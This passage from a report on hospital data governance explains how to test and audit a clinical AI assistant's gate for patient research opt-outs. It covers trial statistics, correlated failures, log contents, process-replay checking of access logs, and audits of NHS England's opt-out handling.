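The last column assumes that every request could wrongly release something, as a research search across all patients could. Scout's users made only about five research requests a day, so a rate of 0.1% would mean one release about every 200 days. A single release in 300 trials raises the limit considerably, since it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. If the hospital then repairs the fault, it needs new test cases, because passing the old 300 shows mainly that the repair worked on them.

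A program can run 3,000 trials overnight. Making them independent is much harder. The gate is ordinary code, so asking the same question about the same patient 300 times tests it once. Suppose the hospital asks ten questions about each of 30 patients. If *m* is the number of questions per patient and ρ measures how alike the results for one patient are, from 0 to 1, the trials are worth roughly this many independent ones:

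*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 300 trials give about as much information as 55 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to about 5%. Adding patients and kinds of document therefore helps more than adding questions.

The limit also applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Staff who write all the questions themselves will probably miss some of the ways doctors ask, so it is better to adapt questions from the assistant's logs.

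### Five steps in a row

Each release decision depends on a chain of five steps, which supply the opt-out list, the patient number, the request purpose, the gate's decision and the restriction on anything saved. If each step works 99% of the time and failures are independent, all five work together with this probability:

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

About one decision in 20 would then involve a failure somewhere, though not every failure releases data. For the whole chain to work 99% of the time, each step would have to work about 99.8% of the time.

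Failures may well not be independent. One wrong patient number can cause errors in the label, the opt-out list lookup and the restriction on a saved summary. This affects the chain as a whole less than one might expect. With five steps that each fail 1% of the time, the chain works 95% of the time if failures never coincide, rising to 99% if they always do.

A backup check is far more useful when its misses are independent of the first check's. If a gate misses 1% of forbidden passages and a second check misses 1% of what gets through, one in 10,000 gets past both. But if both use the same opt-out list, and the gate's misses come from patients left off that list, the second check catches none of them and the rate stays at 1%.

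Failures with a shared cause also tend to affect the same patients repeatedly. If one opted-out patient in 100 is missing from the opt-out list, the average release rate may be only 1%, but every research search could release that patient's records. A hospital should therefore estimate the share of patients affected as well as the share of requests, which is another reason to test with many invented patients.

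### What the log must record

Tests use invented patients, so the hospital also needs a log to review searches of real patients' records. *AGL-1* lists the minimum to record for each search: the query, the identity of the user or agent, the access decision, the sources and their versions, and a reason code for allowing, denying or redacting. The log needs a few more entries to cover an opt-out.

| Additional entry | What a reviewer can check with it |
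|---|---|
| Request purpose, and how the system established it | Whether the user, the workspace or a model supplied a wrong purpose |
| Project number or care relationship | Whether somebody had approved the use |
| Version of the opt-out list and of the rules | Whether the decision was right at the time |
| Patient numbers behind the answer | Whose data the assistant used |
| Where the answer went | Whether a summary or message later crossed into research |

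Logging the version of the opt-out list takes much less space than logging every excluded patient, since a gate that filters before the search may exclude 50,000 patients each time. A reviewer can rerun the search with the list and rules in force at the time and see what it should have returned. This also reveals wrongful refusals, which a log of released passages would not show. The old lists identify patients who have opted out, so only reviewers should be able to open them.

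### Replaying the log against a process

The log then has to be checked. Petković, Prandi and Zannone, in *Purpose Control* (2011), mention that staff at Geneva's university hospitals opened more than 20,000 records a day, far too many to check by hand. They propose using software to compare the log with the normal steps of care.

Their example is close to Mrs Dunne's. A patient called Jane has refused research use of her record. Bob, a cardiologist who has treated her, is also running a clinical trial. If he gives the trial as his purpose, the system shows him only patients who agreed to research, so he says "treatment" instead and gets more records.

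The hospital first draws its treatment process as a diagram: a GP sees the patient and either makes a diagnosis or refers her to a cardiologist, who may order scans, and so on. Each log entry records the user, role, action, record, task, time and whether the task succeeded. It also has a case number, which groups the entries for one course of treatment. The software then works through each case:

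1. It starts at the beginning of the process.
2. For each log entry, it checks whether the entry belongs to a task already under way or to one that could come next.
3. Where the process branches, it keeps track of every position that fits the entries so far.
4. If no position fits the next entry, it flags the case.

The log of Jane's real treatment has 16 entries by three clinicians over about a month, and it passes. Bob's search for trial candidates appears under a different case number, HT-11. That case has one entry, in which Bob reads Jane's record 11 minutes after writing the trial's eligibility criteria. It has no GP visit, referral or diagnosis, so the software flags it. Petković and colleagues prove that the method always finishes, and that it flags a case exactly when no valid run of the process could have produced the log. The proof requires every loop in the process to include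 at least one logged step.

The method is good at catching someone who searches a patient's record, claiming to treat her, and then does nothing else for her. To disguise the search, Bob would have to fake a whole course of treatment, including steps that only a GP or radiologist can perform. He could instead file the search under Jane's real case, but Petković and colleagues point out that this works only while he has a legitimate reason to access her record.

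That protection is weak for Mrs Dunne because her doctor has such a reason all day. Even a log that fits the process perfectly can't show that the purpose was care, as Tschantz and colleagues argued.

Petković and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The log doesn't record a doctor asking for a colleague's opinion by phone, and in an emergency doctors may rightly depart from the process. Petković and colleagues also assume that the log contains a purpose for each action. If 1% of Geneva's 20,000 daily openings departed from the process for good reasons, reviewers would have 200 false alarms to look into every day. Petković and colleagues were working on a way to rank flagged cases by severity. They described their first experiments on speed as encouraging but gave no figures.

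### Audits of opt-outs in England

Audits of how England's health service handled opt-outs show how much the results depend on what the auditors look at. In January 2014 every household received a leaflet offering an opt-out called the type 2 objection. The national data body, then called the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC) and later NHS Digital, had no working way to apply it. About 700,000 patients' objections had not taken effect, according to a formal undertaking to the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), included in HSCIC's board papers (*Health and Social Care Information Centre Board*, 2016). The ICO concluded that HSCIC had processed these patients' data unfairly.

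A government direction then required HSCIC to apply the objections from 29 April 2016, except in systems used mainly for care where separating the other purposes wasn't reasonably practicable. A hospital assistant largely fits that description. Under such an exception, the assistant could release everything to researchers and still pass an audit, so a hospital that publishes a release rate should also state which requests it counted as forbidden.

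Digital Health News (2016) reported that NHS Digital had gone through 2.6 billion records in the clean-up and removed 61.7 million. It had also asked 151 organisations to destroy data they had received, and 58 of them hadn't replied by late August. By October, NHS Digital said that all the organisations holding such data had confirmed its deletion, and that it was respecting objections "robustly and consistently across all our disseminations". ICO auditors visited in December, and ICO's *Statement on NHS Digital (formerly HSCIC) follow-up report* (2017) said they were satisfied, apart from a small amount of remaining work.

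All this time, NHS Digital was sharing the data of patients whose objections the SystmOne software had never sent. HSCIC did know of other gaps in its list. As of April 2016, 223 GP practices, about 3% of the total, had declined to supply their patients' objections, had not yet agreed to supply them, or could not supply them through the normal system.

Recipients of the data are even harder to check. In 2015–16 HSCIC audited 25 of the roughly 400 organisations that received its data, and three of the published reports identified major failures to meet the terms. With two staff, it expected to carry out 30 audits a year, which would mean visiting each organisation about once every 13 years. Auditing every organisation annually would have taken 28 staff.

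Today's opt-out relies largely on hospitals' own declarations. NHS England's *Compliance with the national data opt-out* says that NHS Digital was not responsible for monitoring compliance, and that organisations prove it by publishing a privacy notice and submitting a self-assessment. *National Opt-Out compliance and use of MESH in Research* (2026), a procedure from the Leicester hospital trust UHL, measures compliance by whether staff record their requests to the national checking service. A recorded request doesn't show that the opted-out patients' records stayed out of the study.

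NHS England audits organisations that receive its data and can suspend their access, according to its *Data Sharing Audits*. In March 2025 its auditors examined UK Biobank, which passes data on to other researchers. NHS England reported that the auditors sampled 25 of those researchers' projects at random and found that every application matched the permitted purposes. By the earlier formula, 25 successes out of 25 are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 11%. The auditors read applications, agreements and annual reports, but the report relies on UK Biobank's confirmation for what people actually did with the data.

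NHS England's May 2026 audit of an Oxford research unit was less favourable and listed five breaches of the agreement. One was that the unit had no programme for auditing the organisations to which it passed data. The report again relies on the unit's own confirmation that it used the data only for the agreed purpose. Neither audit tested whether opt-outs were honoured.

Auditors would get better evidence from tests with invented patients than from a confirmation that opt-outs were honoured. NHS England already supplies test data for its checking service so that hospitals can see whether their connection works. An auditor could extend this to a hospital's assistant by adding records for a few hundred invented patients to its index, registering opt-outs for half of them without telling the hospital which half, and then running the research searches.
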